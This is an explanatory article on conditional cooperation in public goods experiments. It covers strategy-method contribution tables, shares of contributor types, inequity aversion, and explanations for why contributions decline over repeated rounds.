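The participants were 44 Zurich undergraduates in groups of four, with 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4. After passing ten control questions, each student made an "unconditional" choice of how many tokens to contribute. Each then filled in a 21-row table, entering a contribution for each average amount the other three might give, from 0 to 20 tokens. There was no time limit, and nobody knew what the others had chosen.

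One participant then threw a four-sided die to decide whose table would count. In each group, the member with that number gave the amount in their table, and the other three gave their unconditional amounts. Suppose the unconditional choices are 4, 6, 8 and 10 tokens, and the student who chose 10 has the number thrown. The other three give an average of 6. If this student's table has a 5 in the row for 6, the student gives 5 tokens instead of 10. The fund then holds 23 tokens and pays 9.2 to each member, so this student earns 24.2.

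Every entry could therefore affect someone's earnings. When a student's table counts, the other three have already made their choices, and the student loses 0.6 on each token given, whichever row applies. Someone who cares only about money should enter zero in all 21 rows. Because there are no later rounds, a student whose entries rise with the others' contributions can't be trying to gain from their future generosity.

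The unconditional choice leaves slightly more room for strategy, since a contribution might prompt the fourth student to give more. Fischbacher and colleagues thought this could make giving worthwhile even for a selfish student. With these payoffs, however, a selfish student would still lose by giving if the fourth student matched the others' rounded average. Each extra token loses the giver 0.6 and raises that average by at most one, so the fourth student would add at most one token, which would return 0.4 to the giver. The 13 students who entered only zeros in their tables nevertheless gave an average of 2 tokens in the unconditional choice.

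The method gives students only a small incentive to answer truthfully. In Fischbacher and Gächter's later sessions, a token in this task was worth 0.35 Swiss francs. If the others give 8 tokens on average, a selfish student who matches them instead of entering zero loses 4.8 tokens, or 1.68 francs. The student's table counts only one time in four, so the expected loss is 0.42 francs.

### Types of schedule

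These invented schedules show the patterns researchers look for. Each row gives a few of a student's 21 entries:

| Type | Others give 0 | Others give 5 | Others give 10 | Others give 15 | Others give 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free rider | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect matcher | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Imperfect matcher | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Triangle contributor | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

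Half of the 44 students in the 2001 experiment were conditional cooperators, but only four of them exactly matched what the others in their group gave. Most of the rest gave less than the others. In the conditional cooperators' tables, only 12 percent of entries were above the amount the others gave. Another 30 percent of students were free riders, and 14 percent were triangle contributors, who roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less and less as the others gave more. Of the remaining three students, one gave a single token in every row and two had no clear pattern.

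Fischbacher and Gächter used the same method with 140 Zurich students and found similar shares of each type. They classed 55 percent as conditional cooperators, 23 percent as free riders and 12 percent as triangle contributors, and could not classify the other 10 percent. Thirteen students exactly matched the average contribution of their other group members, about the same share as in 2001.

A straight line fitted to all 140 tables rises from about 1 token when the others give nothing to about 9.5 when they give all 20. The line averages the free riders' zeros with the tables of students who matched the others closely, so it does not show that a typical student gives about half of what the others give.

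### How common each type is

By 2018, enough researchers had repeated the experiment for Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, to combine 17 replications with more than 7,000 participants. They found that researchers had not always sorted people by the same rules, so they wrote more precise ones:

- A free rider enters zero in every row.
- An unconditional cooperator enters the same amount, above zero, in every row.
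- A conditional cooperator's entries rise without ever falling, or have a correlation of at least 0.5 with the others' average.
- A triangle contributor's entries rise to a peak and then fall.
- Everyone else belongs to a residual category.

Under these rules, conditional cooperation was the most common pattern in the combined data and free riding was frequent. Unconditional cooperation was very rare.

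Later studies, mostly online, have found more conditional cooperators than in Zurich. Eichenseer and Moser (2019), in *Conditional cooperation*, tested American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Gächter and Marino Fages (2023), in *Using the Strategy Method and Elicited Beliefs to Explain Group Size*, recruited British people aged 18 to 25, most of them students. *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* (2025) reports a Hungarian questionnaire, also answered mostly by students, with no money at stake.

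| Study | Participants | Conditional cooperators | Free riders | Triangle contributors | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischbacher and colleagues, 2001 | 44 | 50% | 30% | 14% | 7% |
| Fischbacher and Gächter | 140 | 55% | 23% | 12% | 10% |
| Eichenseer and Moser | 232 | 79% | 14% | 3% | 4% |
| Gächter and Marino Fages, first study | 936 | 81% | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| Hungarian questionnaire | 265 | 80% | 7% | 1% | 11% |

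Conditional cooperators are the largest group in every row, but the share of free riders ranges from 5 to 30 percent. The two Zurich experiments were also the only ones run in a laboratory, so the table can't show whether the people or the setting caused the difference.

The label "conditional cooperator" also covers people who give very little. Under Thöni and Volk's rules, a student who enters zero in the first 20 rows and one token in the last is a conditional cooperator, because the entries rise and never fall. The student from 2001 who gave one token whatever the others did would be an unconditional cooperator.

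*New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* proposes reserving the word "cooperator" for people who give at least as much as the others. Of the Hungarian respondents, 43 percent matched the others exactly and another 17 percent always gave at least as much. A further 14 percent, whom the study renames conditional free riders, gave no more than the others in any row. By this standard, about 60 percent of the respondents were conditional cooperators, not 80 percent. The stricter standard would exclude far more of the conditional cooperators in the 2001 experiment, because most of them gave less than the others.

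### Why anyone would match the others

Altruism and warm glow do not explain why students enter larger contributions in the table when the others give more. With either motive, the benefit and cost of contributing a token are the same whether the others give 2 tokens or 18. An altruistic student should therefore enter the same number in every row, but almost nobody does this except free riders, who enter zero.

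Inequality aversion, which Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt modelled in 1999 under the name of inequity aversion, can produce one. In their model, player i's satisfaction is:

Uᵢ = πᵢ − α/(n − 1) × Σ max(πⱼ − πᵢ, 0) − β/(n − 1) × Σ max(πᵢ − πⱼ, 0)

Here πᵢ is the player's own earnings, and the sums run over the other n − 1 players. The first sum adds up how far the player is behind each person who earns more, and the second how far the player is ahead of each person who earns less. The number α measures how much the player dislikes being behind, and β how much the player dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is below 1 and that people dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead.

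Suppose the other players all give the same amount. The fund pays everyone equally, so any difference in earnings comes from the tokens people keep. A player who gives one token less than the others earns 1 − m more, where m is the MPCR, and moves one token ahead of each of them. Being ahead costs β/(n − 1) for each of the n − 1 others, or β in total. Matching is therefore better than undercutting only if:

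β > 1 − m

With the Zurich payoffs, a student prefers to match the others' contributions only if β is above 0.6. Suppose the other three each give 10 tokens. A student who also gives 10 earns 26, the same as everyone else. A student who gives nothing earns 32, while the others earn 22. Someone with a β of 0.8 subtracts 8 for being 10 tokens ahead, which leaves 24, so they prefer to match. Someone with a β of 0.4 subtracts only 4, which leaves 28, so they prefer to keep everything. Nobody in the model gives more than the others, because that would reduce their earnings and also put them behind.

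When the others give equal amounts, the model allows only perfect matchers and free riders. But the table mentions only the average, so students may imagine that the others give different amounts, and the model can then produce imperfect matching. If the others give 4, 6 and 8 tokens, for example, a student with a β above 0.6 gives 4, two less than the average. A fifth token would cost the student 0.6 and leave them earning less than the person who gave 4, and the smaller lead over the other two would not make up for this.

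The condition also implies that conditional cooperation should depend heavily on the MPCR. In their second study, with 1,200 participants, Gächter and Marino Fages compared groups of three with an MPCR of 0.4 and groups of 30 with an MPCR of 0.04. In groups of 30, the original die throw would make any one person's table count only one time in 30, so they also tried a version in which each table counted half of the time whatever the group's size. In that version, 83 percent of people in the small groups and 79 percent in the large ones were conditional cooperators. The average table entry was 4.3 out of 10 tokens in the small groups and 3.8 in the large ones.

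That is a small change given how much the cost differs. At an MPCR of 0.04, matching requires a β above 0.96, which means a person must be willing to give up 96 cents to avoid being one dollar ahead of everyone else. It is hard to believe that most people dislike inequality this much, so many of these conditional cooperators must have had other reasons for matching.

The cost of cooperating seems to matter more in simpler games. Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2024) found that people were more likely to return another person's cooperation when they had less to gain by refusing, and when refusing would hurt the other person more. They concluded that conditional cooperation depends on how a person's concern for others interacts with the payoffs, and is not a fixed trait.

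Students might also fill in a rising table out of reciprocity, the wish to repay kindness with kindness, or out of conformity, taking others' behaviour as a guide to what is normal. Some may feel guilty about giving less than the others expect. Others may misunderstand the payoffs, since people also fill in rising tables when they know they are playing with computers. The table records only how much someone gives in each row, so it cannot separate these explanations.

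Personality tests have done little to explain why people cooperate conditionally. In *The Importance of Reciprocity*, Bartosch and Mischkowski expected conditional cooperation to be more strongly related to Agreeableness, which in their questionnaire covers patience and forgiveness, than to Honesty-Humility, a reluctance to exploit people. In two studies with 521 participants, conditional cooperation was related to how people divided money between themselves and someone else, but not to either trait.

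### Triangle contributors

Inequity aversion does not explain triangle contributors. In *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation*, Otsubo, Kido and Mori (2026) put the share of these contributors at about 10 percent across samples and noted that researchers have often dismissed the pattern as noise or merged it with other categories.

Otsubo and his co-authors used simulated evolution to look for settings in which the pattern would be profitable. Their simulated players always gave, never gave, matched the others or followed a triangle strategy, and strategies that earned more became more common in the next generation. Matchers came to dominate in small groups. Triangle contributors became the most common type in groups of about 7 to 13, if the fund paid little until contributions approached a threshold and then paid much more.

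In such a game, it makes sense to contribute until the group has enough and then stop. A group of only triangle contributors stays just below the threshold, but one member who always gives is enough to push the group over the threshold. That member gains from giving, and the triangle contributors gain by holding back, so the two types can survive together.

The standard game has no threshold, so the simulations can explain triangle contributors in the laboratory only if students carry over habits from situations where a group needs only a certain amount of help.

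### Whether the tables predict real contributions

Fischbacher and Gächter had their 140 students fill in the table and play ten rounds in changing groups. In each round, the students also stated how much they expected the other three to give. If a student expects the others to give 10 tokens on average and wrote 6 in that row of the table, the predicted contribution is 6.

The predictions were informative but far from exact. Students with steeper tables responded more strongly to their expectations during play (correlation 0.39), and students with higher entries gave more on average (correlation 0.40). The order of the tasks made no significant difference, so the agreement is not just due to students filling in the table first and then trying to be consistent with it.

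During play, students' contributions were closer to what they expected the others to give than their tables implied. Fischbacher and Gächter estimated this with a regression that left out the tenth of students they could not classify. The regression predicts that the student whose table gave a predicted contribution of 6 would contribute about 7.8. Contributions followed the tables more closely as the game went on. Among students with the same expectations, each extra token in the predicted contribution was associated with giving 0.39 more tokens in the first five rounds and 0.61 more in the last five.

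Free riders were not entirely consistent either. Of the 140 students, 32 entered zeros throughout the table, but only about 20 gave nothing in any of the ten rounds. At least a dozen students therefore gave something in the repeated game even though they stated, before or after it, that they would give nothing whatever the others did.

In *The behavioral validity of the strategy method in public good experiments*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Quercia (2012) compared each person's table with that person's ordinary decisions. People whose tables showed conditional cooperation also cooperated conditionally in their ordinary decisions, and free riders gave less than everyone else. Decisions matched the tables best in one-shot games and in the later rounds of repeated ones. Fischbacher and colleagues attributed the mismatch in early rounds to strategic behaviour, which fits the finding that some selfish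 people give while there is still time to influence the group.

Expectations matter beyond what the tables predict, and strategy cannot be the whole reason. Gächter and Marino Fages followed the original table with a single ordinary game, in which nobody could gain later by giving. Contributions were still only 0.56 tokens higher for each extra token the table predicted, and a further 0.41 tokens higher for each extra token people expected from others. Gächter and Marino Fages suggested that a specific expectation stands out more when people make one decision than when they fill in a table. Careless entries would have a similar effect, because they make the table a less accurate measure of what a person wants.

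### Whether the table encourages matching

A table that lists the others' contributions row by row may suggest that answers should vary. A student without a clear view can also fill it in quickly by copying the number at the start of each row. The Hungarian respondents, who had no money at stake, matched the others' contributions exactly more than four times as often as the Zurich students did. However, the share of conditional cooperators in Hungary was almost the same as in the paid online studies, so a lack of payment alone probably doesn't create the pattern.

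People also respond to one another's contributions without filling in a table, as most of Houser and Kurzban's students did. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) classified Honduran villagers by how they played and found that 48 percent were conditional cooperators, though 40 percent fitted none of its types.

Eichenseer and Moser tested the influence of the format more directly by giving the same 232 people a much shorter task. In a two-person game, each player either sends or keeps. If both send, they earn 20 points each, and if both keep, they earn 10 each. If only one sends, the sender earns nothing and the other player earns 30. Participants stated what they would do as the second player if the first player sent and if the first player kept.

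In this short game, 58 percent of participants were conditional cooperators, who sent only if the first player did, and 34 percent always kept. When the same people filled in the 21-row table, 79 percent were classified as conditional cooperators and 14 percent as free riders. Of the 78 who always kept in the short game, 44 filled in the table like conditional cooperators.

Inequity aversion predicts a difference in the opposite direction. In the short game, a second player who keeps after the first has sent ends up 30 points ahead, and sending is better for anyone whose aversion to being ahead, β, is above one-third. Matching in the table requires a β above 0.6, so people who match for this reason should also send in the short game.

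Eichenseer and Moser suspected that some people did not fully understand the longer task and looked cooperative by mistake. But the short game also forces people to choose between giving everything and giving nothing. Someone willing to give 5 tokens when the others give 10 can say so in the longer task's table, but may well keep their tokens when the only alternative is to send them all. When Eichenseer and Moser sorted the tables by Fallucchi and colleagues' method, 37 of the 78 people who always kept in the short game were weak conditional cooperators, whose contributions rose with the others' but stayed lower. Only ten were strong conditional cooperators, who matched the others' contributions.

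The people who cooperated conditionally in the short game were much more consistent, and 93 percent of them also did so in the table. In all, 125 of the 232 participants (54 percent) were conditional cooperators in both tasks.

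## How conditional cooperation and discouragement produce the decline

Conditional cooperation alone does not make contributions fall. If all students expect the others to repeat their last contributions, and then match the average of those contributions, the overall average stays at its starting level. For it to keep falling, students must on average keep giving less than they have just seen others give. Researchers have suggested discouragement, imperfect matching and deliberate withholding as explanations.

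Discouragement means contributing less after finding that others gave less than hoped. A student who is willing to match a generous group but meets free riders comes to expect less from others and gives less, while remaining as willing to match as before. In 1995 Andreoni attributed the decline to "frustrated attempts at kindness". The process starts only if somebody gives little, like the free rider in the earlier example, whose three matching partners went from 12 tokens each to almost nothing.

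Imperfect matching can lower contributions even in a group with no free riders. If every member wants to give a little less than the others, each round's average will be lower than the last.

Students might also withhold their tokens to punish free riders. The standard game gives them no way to fine a free rider, so all they can do is stop giving. With the Zurich payoffs, a student who holds back 10 tokens reduces the free rider's earnings by 4. But the other two members also lose 4 each, however generous they have been, and the punisher gains 6, so an observer can't tell the punishment from greed.

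In an ordinary game, each of these would make students give less after seeing a low total. To tell them apart, researchers have asked students what they expect others to give, hidden the group's contributions, changed who plays with whom, and checked whether students are still willing to match others' contributions.

### Following the average schedule

The straight line fitted to all 140 of Fischbacher and Gächter's tables shows how quickly imperfect matching could work. Its equation is:

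contribution = 0.956 + 0.425 × (average contribution of the others)

The students gave about 8 tokens on average in the first round of the repeated game. Suppose everyone follows the line and expects the others to repeat their last contributions. In round two, each student gives 0.956 + 0.425 × 8, or about 4.4 tokens. In round three, each gives 0.956 + 0.425 × 4.4, or about 2.8 tokens, and in round four, about 2.1.

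Contributions stop falling at the point on the line where the average student gives as much as the others do, which is 0.956 / (1 − 0.425), or about 1.7 tokens. In each round they fall by 57.5 percent of the remaining distance to that level, so they nearly reach it by round five. They never reach zero, because the average student would still give about one token if the others gave nothing.

When the 32 free riders are left out, the line for the other 108 students is higher, at about 1.24 + 0.55 × the others' contribution. A group that started at 8 tokens and followed this line would still fall to about 2.8. Free riders make the decline faster and deeper, but the other students' contribution tables are enough to produce most of it.

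### How expectations slow the decline

Real contributions in Zurich fell much more slowly than this. A straight line through them drops by 0.64 tokens a round, from 7.7 in round one to 2.0 in round ten. One reason is that students did not simply expect the last round to repeat itself. Fischbacher and Gächter found that the students' forecasts followed this equation:

new expectation = 0.118 + 0.569 × old expectation + 0.415 × (what the others just gave)

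A student who expected 10 tokens and saw 6 would therefore expect 8.3 next time. Students give more weight to their old expectation than to the new evidence, so a disappointing round moves their expectation less than halfway to what they saw. The equation was much the same in the first and second halves of the game. After controlling for past expectations and contributions, there was no significant further downward trend.

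A second equation related contributions to these expectations and to the tables:

contribution = −0.473 + 0.242 × (amount in the student's table) + 0.666 × expectation

The table amount is what the student entered in the table for the average contribution they expect from the others. If a student expects 10 tokens, the average line gives a table amount of 5.2, and the equation then gives a contribution of 7.4, which is still less than the student expects from the others.

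The next table compares the two calculations with the actual trend. The middle columns start from a contribution of 8 and an expectation of 10, roughly where the trend in the students' forecasts begins.

| Round | Average schedule alone | Expectation, from the equations | Contribution, from the equations | Trend in actual contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 9.1 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
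| 3 | 2.8 | 8.1 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 6.4 | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| 7 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

In every row, students expect larger contributions from others than they get. After each disappointment, they lower their expectations a little and contribute slightly less than they now expect from others.

### Pessimism, mixed types or imperfect matching

To find out which part of this process was responsible, Fischbacher and Gächter replaced each student with a simulated player. The players started with the students' own first contributions and expectations, and met one another in the same order as the students had. The researchers then changed one assumption at a time:

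| How players form expectations | How players give | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| They expect the last round to repeat itself | They match their expectation exactly | Contributions stay near 8 tokens |
| They follow the estimated equation | They match their expectation exactly | Contributions stay near 8 tokens |
| They expect the last round to repeat itself | They follow the students' own tables | Contributions fall much faster than in the real game |
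| They follow the estimated equation | They combine the tables with their expectations, as the students did | Contributions fall as in the real game |

The second row shows why Fischbacher and Gächter do not attribute the decline to growing pessimism. When players match exactly, the contributions they expect equal those they see, so the two weights in the expectations equation can be added together. Their sum, 0.984, is not significantly different from 1. Even taken literally and without the constant, it would reduce contributions by only 14 percent over nine rounds. With the constant, an expectation of 8 tokens becomes 7.99. The students did become more pessimistic, but only because contributions were falling.

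They also tested whether the mixture of types mattered by giving every simulated player the same average schedule. Contributions fell almost as before but levelled off in the last rounds, whereas the real students' contributions kept falling. The researchers concluded that differences between people matter surprisingly little for the decline, and that it happens mainly because people want to give less than others.

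Giving everybody the average schedule does not remove the influence of free riders, because the average is low partly due to them. If 77 percent of students matched others' contributions exactly and 23 percent never gave, the average schedule would also be well below perfect matching, and contributions would also fall. The average schedule of the other 108 students is better evidence that free riders are not essential to the decline, because it is higher but still leads contributions down to 2.8 tokens.

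The close fit in the last row is also less impressive because both equations come from the same ten rounds that the simulation reproduces. The correlation between predicted and actual contributions was only 0.46, so the simulation matches the average far better than individual contributions.

### Hiding what the others gave

Students can react to low contributions only if they find out about them. Neugebauer, Perote and colleagues (2009), in *Selfish-biased conditional cooperation*, tested what happens when they don't. In a laboratory in Bari, 36 people played ten rounds in fixed groups of three, with 50 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.5. In every round, they also guessed their two partners' total contribution and earned more for better guesses. Half saw the partners' actual total and their own earnings after each round, while the other half learned nothing until the end.

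| | First contribution | Average contribution | First guess | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 35% | 24% | 43% | 33% |
| Without feedback | 39% | 41% | 47% | 51% |

Contributions and guesses both fell by about 2 percentage points a round with feedback, but neither declined significantly without it. Thinking about the same decision ten times therefore did not by itself lead participants to free ride. They also did not give mainly to influence their partners, since participants whose partners could not see their contributions gave at least as much.

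Neugebauer and colleagues concluded that, of the explanations they tested, their results left only imperfect matching combined with expectations that follow experience. Contributions did not decline when they were hidden, but hiding them would also have prevented discouragement and punishment, so this result does not favour imperfect matching over either of them. Participants' guesses about what their partners would give do favour it. In each condition, only three of the 18 participants gave more on average than they expected from a partner, and the average contribution was below the average guess by 8 to 10 percent of the endowment. In the feedback condition, participants gave about two-thirds of a token more for each additional token they expected from each partner.

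One group in the published data shows how hard it can be to explain a person's behavior with a single cause. A participant gave all 50 tokens in round one and expected both partners to do the same, but they gave 2 and 25. In round two, the participant gave half and expected the partners to give half, but they gave nothing and 25. The participant then gave nothing for the remaining eight rounds, despite still expecting the partners to give about a quarter of their tokens in almost all of those rounds. Discouragement explains the first cut well, but someone who was only discouraged should have kept giving about a quarter. The drop to zero looks more like anger, or a decision that giving did not pay.

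Only six groups received feedback, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain. The uninformed participants saw neither their partners' contributions nor their own earnings, so they could not be disappointed in anybody or notice which choices had made them money. Later experiments have tried to separate these two kinds of information.

### Putting givers with givers

If free riders discourage everyone else, willing givers should keep giving when they play mostly with one another. Gunnthorsdottir, Houser and McCabe (2007), in *Disposition, history and contributions in public goods experiments*, measured how cooperative people were by their first contribution, which other players had not yet influenced. They then compared similarly cooperative people who had met different partners, and found that the decline came mainly from cooperative people who gave less after being repeatedly grouped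 with free riders.

The working-paper version, *Disposition, History and Contributions in Public Goods Experiments*, describes how the experimenters varied these experiences. They formed new groups at random in one condition and sorted people by how much they gave in the other. Sorting tended to keep cooperative people together, and they gave significantly more than under random grouping.

In *Heterogeneous Agents in Public Goods Experiments*, Burlando and Guala (2005) used four methods to classify people as free riders, cooperators or reciprocators, then formed groups of a single type. Average contributions rose. Groups of free riders showed the usual decline, while groups of cooperators and groups of reciprocators kept their contributions high and fairly stable.

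This is good evidence for discouragement, and it counts against the view that imperfect matching alone explains the decline. Based on the Zurich tables, a group without free riders should still lose about two-thirds of its contributions. Either the reciprocators in these groups matched others' contributions more closely than the Zurich students did, or playing with similar people gave them another reason to keep contributing.

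Students may keep contributing longer if they know that the others in their group are cooperative. In *Social Learning and Voluntary Cooperation Among Like-Minded People*, Gächter and Thöni (2005) told cooperative people that their group was like-minded. These groups sustained more cooperation than even the most cooperative of the randomly formed groups. In an experiment that Ashley and colleagues describe, Angela de Oliveira, Rachel Croson and Catherine Eckel found that groups of reciprocators gave more than groups of free riders, and that the gap was larger when people knew one another's types. A student who knows that the group has no free riders can treat one low total as an accident instead of becoming discouraged.

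Gächter and Thöni also put free riders together. These groups cooperated at a high level for a time before cooperation collapsed, although Gächter and Thöni had expected them to give nothing. If even free riders will give while it pays to do so, some of the steady giving in the cooperative groups may also have been strategic.

Guido, Robbett and Romaniuc (2018) surveyed 62 papers on how groups form in public goods games and similar dilemmas. They found that cooperators were highly sensitive to the presence of free riders, whether people chose their own groups or the experimenter assigned them.

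### Optimists and pessimists

A student who gives nothing in the first round is not necessarily selfish. Chaudhuri, Paichayontvijit and Smith (2017), in *Belief heterogeneity and contributions decay among conditional cooperators in public goods games*, found that conditional cooperators start with very different expectations of their partners, and that those who expect little from others contribute little themselves. They called this "conditional free-riding" and argued that differing expectations can add to the decline, beyond the effect of any selfish bias or real free riders.

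Differing expectations alone do not make average contributions fall. Suppose two optimists give 14 tokens each and two pessimists give 6 each, for an average of 10. If each person then matches the average of the other three, the optimists drop to 8.7 and the pessimists rise to 11.3, so the group average is still 10. It falls only if the optimists reduce their contributions by more than the pessimists increase theirs.

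Ashley and colleagues found this kind of imbalance in data from Isaac and Walker and from Andreoni. Students who had given more than the rest of their group wanted to cut their next contribution by about 60 percent of the excess, while those who had given less did not significantly raise theirs. If the group of four behaves this way, the pessimists stay at 6 tokens and the optimists gradually reduce their contributions towards that level. The average falls from 10 to 8.4 in round two and to 6.5 by round five, although the group contains no free riders and nobody has changed their mind about the game.

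This imbalance led Ashley and colleagues to favour inequality aversion, since generous students end up earning less than the others. But discouragement could produce the same behaviour. They had no data on what students expected, so they could not tell whether the generous students had lost hope or disliked earning less.

Expectations can also recover. *Belief Heterogeneity and the Restart Effect in a Public Goods Game* (Chaudhuri, 2018) studied 188 business and economics undergraduates in Auckland, who played in groups of four with two surprise restarts. Some kept the same partners until each restart, when they got new ones. Among those who also gave forecasts, contributions rose from 25 to 39 percent at the first restart. Their forecasts rose too, and most of the increase in contributions came from students who had been optimistic at the start of the experiment. This is consistent with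 disappointment having lowered their expectations but not their willingness to cooperate.

But asking students about their expectations seems to have weakened the effect. Among students who kept the same partners and made no forecasts, contributions jumped from 22 to 68 percent. Among strangers, the rise was not significant, whether or not they made forecasts. A discouraged student should also welcome a fresh start with strangers, so part of the jump among partners was probably strategic.

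### Withholding as punishment

In the linear game, it is hard to prove that players hold back tokens as punishment, because holding them back always earns a player more. Games in which players give in turn offer a better test. The economist Hal Varian showed in 1994 that a player who moves first can gain by giving nothing, if the second player values the public good enough to pay for it alone. A selfish second player would then contribute, so one who refuses gives up money. Gächter and his co-authors ran such a game and found that second players were willing to punish free-riding first players by withholding contributions, but not to reward first players who had contributed.

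People do therefore withhold out of resentment, at least when they know who deserves it, which they don't in the standard game. Ashley and colleagues found that generous students cut back by about as much in Andreoni's reshuffled groups as in Isaac and Walker's fixed ones. If they were cutting back mainly to punish, they should do it less when their groups change, so punishment aimed at particular people is unlikely to explain most of the reaction. Some students may still take out their annoyance on their next group.

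Not all conditional cooperators want to punish, either. Albrecht and co-authors measured how 628 people cooperated and how they used a separate option to punish others. The two usually matched as expected, but a sizeable share of conditional cooperators did not punish at all, and some free riders punished people for not contributing. This is only indirect evidence about withholding contributions, because someone who won't pay to punish may still be glad to punish when doing so earns them money.

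### When the willingness to match fades

The discouragement and imperfect matching explanations both depend on students' contribution schedules staying the same while their expectations change. Fischbacher and Gächter found some support for this, since the tables looked much the same whether students filled them in before or after the ten rounds. In groups of about 70 each, 14 students entered only zeros before playing and 18 did so afterward.

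Luciano Andreozzi, Matteo Ploner and Ali Seyhun Saral ran a stricter test in *The stability of conditional cooperation* by asking for a new schedule in every round. Their 134 students at the University of Trento played a two-person game ten times with changing partners. Each player had 100 tokens and could send none, 50 or all of them to the other player, and the experimenters tripled the amount sent. Before learning who would move first, students stated what they would send as first mover and what they would send as second mover in response to each of the three amounts.

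Pessimism about the other player should not affect a response plan of this kind, because the plan already covers every amount the other player might send. Yet only 26 percent of the students kept the same plan for all ten rounds. Many of those who stopped matching exactly ended up planning to send nothing whatever the other player did, while hardly anyone switched the other way. The odds of choosing a conditionally cooperative plan fell by about 21 percent a round, and by about 16 percent a round even after adjusting for what students expected of others.

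The researchers considered several reasons why cooperation faded. Students might stop rewarding generosity once they learn that others would not reward it, which resembles withholding as punishment. They might have cooperated strategically, since they could meet the same person again. Or they might gradually notice that responding generously to an anonymous stranger earns them nothing. To test the first explanation, the researchers showed some first movers their partner's full response plan. Cooperation faded no faster in those sessions, so they leaned towards the last explanation, that students gradually learn generosity earns them nothing.

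The change in plans therefore counts against any explanation based on expectations alone. The Zurich students may not have changed in the same way, however. A Trento student who sent 100 tokens lost all 100, whereas a Zurich student got back 40 percent of any contribution. The Trento students also revised their plans after every result, which gave them many more chances to reconsider. Earlier studies that asked the same people several times found that the overall shares of types were stable, but individuals moved between types. In one five-month study, nearly half of the participants changed type at least once in three sessions.

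### A scripted group member

In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) changed one group member and controlled what that member gave, whereas sorting experiments change everyone a student plays with. They recruited adults online, about a third of them students, and placed them in fixed groups of three people and one computer program. Everyone had 100 tokens in each of ten rounds, and the MPCR was 0.375. The program gave everything, gave nothing or matched the group's previous average. Half of the participants believed the fourth member was a person and half knew it was an AI, but this made no detectable difference to how much they gave.

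If discouragement produces the decline, contributions should depend heavily on the program's behaviour. Participants should lose hope quickly when the program never gives, but have little reason for disappointment when it always gives everything. If the 236 participants had followed the Zurich average schedule, their contributions would have settled near 26 tokens with the generous program and near 7 with the free-riding one.

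Instead, contributions started at roughly 40 to 50 tokens and drifted down to between 30 and 40 with all three programs. Groups with the generous program tended to give slightly more than the rest, but groups with the free-riding program gave more than those with the matching program. Participants gave only about 0.14 tokens more for each extra token their three partners had given on average. If one partner gave 100 tokens instead of none, that average would rise by 33, which at that rate would add fewer than 5 tokens to the participant's next contribution.

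The decline in groups with the generous program is the hardest to explain by discouragement. If each participant gave 45 tokens, the other three members of the group, including the program, gave an average of 63. So a typical participant saw the others give more than they did, yet still gave less as the game went on. Imperfect matching can explain why contributions fell, but not why they fell so similarly in groups with a free rider. The decline may therefore also have causes that have little to do with what other people give.

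This result is weaker evidence than the raw similarity between the programs suggests. Mutzner and colleagues tested for differences between the programs while holding the others' previous contributions constant, which removes the main way a generous or selfish partner could affect participants. There were only about 26 groups for each program, too few to rule out modest differences. Participants also saw only their group's total, so two other people's choices partly hid the program's contributions. A free rider whom everyone could identify might have discouraged them more. The experiment still counts against the idea that one free rider is usually enough to make a willing group give up.

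## Misunderstanding the game and learning from payoffs

Explanations based on conditional cooperation, discouragement and strategic giving all assume that students know how contributing a token affects their earnings. Burton-Chellew and West instead defend what they call the confused learners hypothesis. In their view, students mostly want money for themselves but begin the game unsure or mistaken about how to get it. After some rounds they notice that they earn more when they give less, so contributions fall even if nobody is disappointed in the others.

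Confusion in this sense differs from the random decision errors in Anderson and colleagues' model, because a confused student can have a clear and consistent but wrong view of the game. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, suggest that some students may mistake the game for one with a threshold, where contributing pays only if enough others also contribute. A selfish student who believes this will give more when others give more, and will fill in the strategy-method table just as a conditional cooperator would.

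### Giving when kindness achieves nothing

In 1995 Andreoni tested whether students contribute out of confusion. They played the usual game for tokens, but he paid them cash according to how their token earnings ranked against other students'. The total payout was fixed, so contributing could not make the group richer and could only lower the contributor's rank. Andreoni therefore took contributions under these rules as a sign of confusion rather than kindness. Ranking might also make students more competitive, so he showed other students their ranks but paid them in the ordinary way.

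Other researchers, including Houser and Kurzban in 2002, replaced the rest of the group with computers. Nobody else then earns anything from a contribution, so a student who gives only loses money. According to Burton-Chellew and West, estimates of the share of confused participants were around half in the early studies, but only 4 to 10 percent in the two Zurich studies that used the strategy method.

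The lower figures match the shares of Zurich students whose tables showed no clear pattern, so anyone whose table did show one counted as understanding the game. *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2016) casts doubt on that inference, because people who played with computers divided into the same types as people who play with one another.

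Katuščák and Miklánek (2023), in *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, put the share of conditional cooperators at about 50 percent both in that experiment and in an earlier one with computers by Paul Ferraro and Christian Vossler. The participants had answered control questions beforehand. In the 2016 experiment, conditional cooperators were also more likely than free riders to misunderstand the game. The types that researchers have attributed to differences in kindness may therefore partly reflect how well people understood the game.

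### The dispute over what these tests show

Researchers have argued about this ever since, and Hausladen and colleagues still found no consensus in 2026. Much of the argument concerns control questions, which usually ask students to calculate earnings from a given set of contributions. A student can answer these correctly without considering which contribution earns the most.

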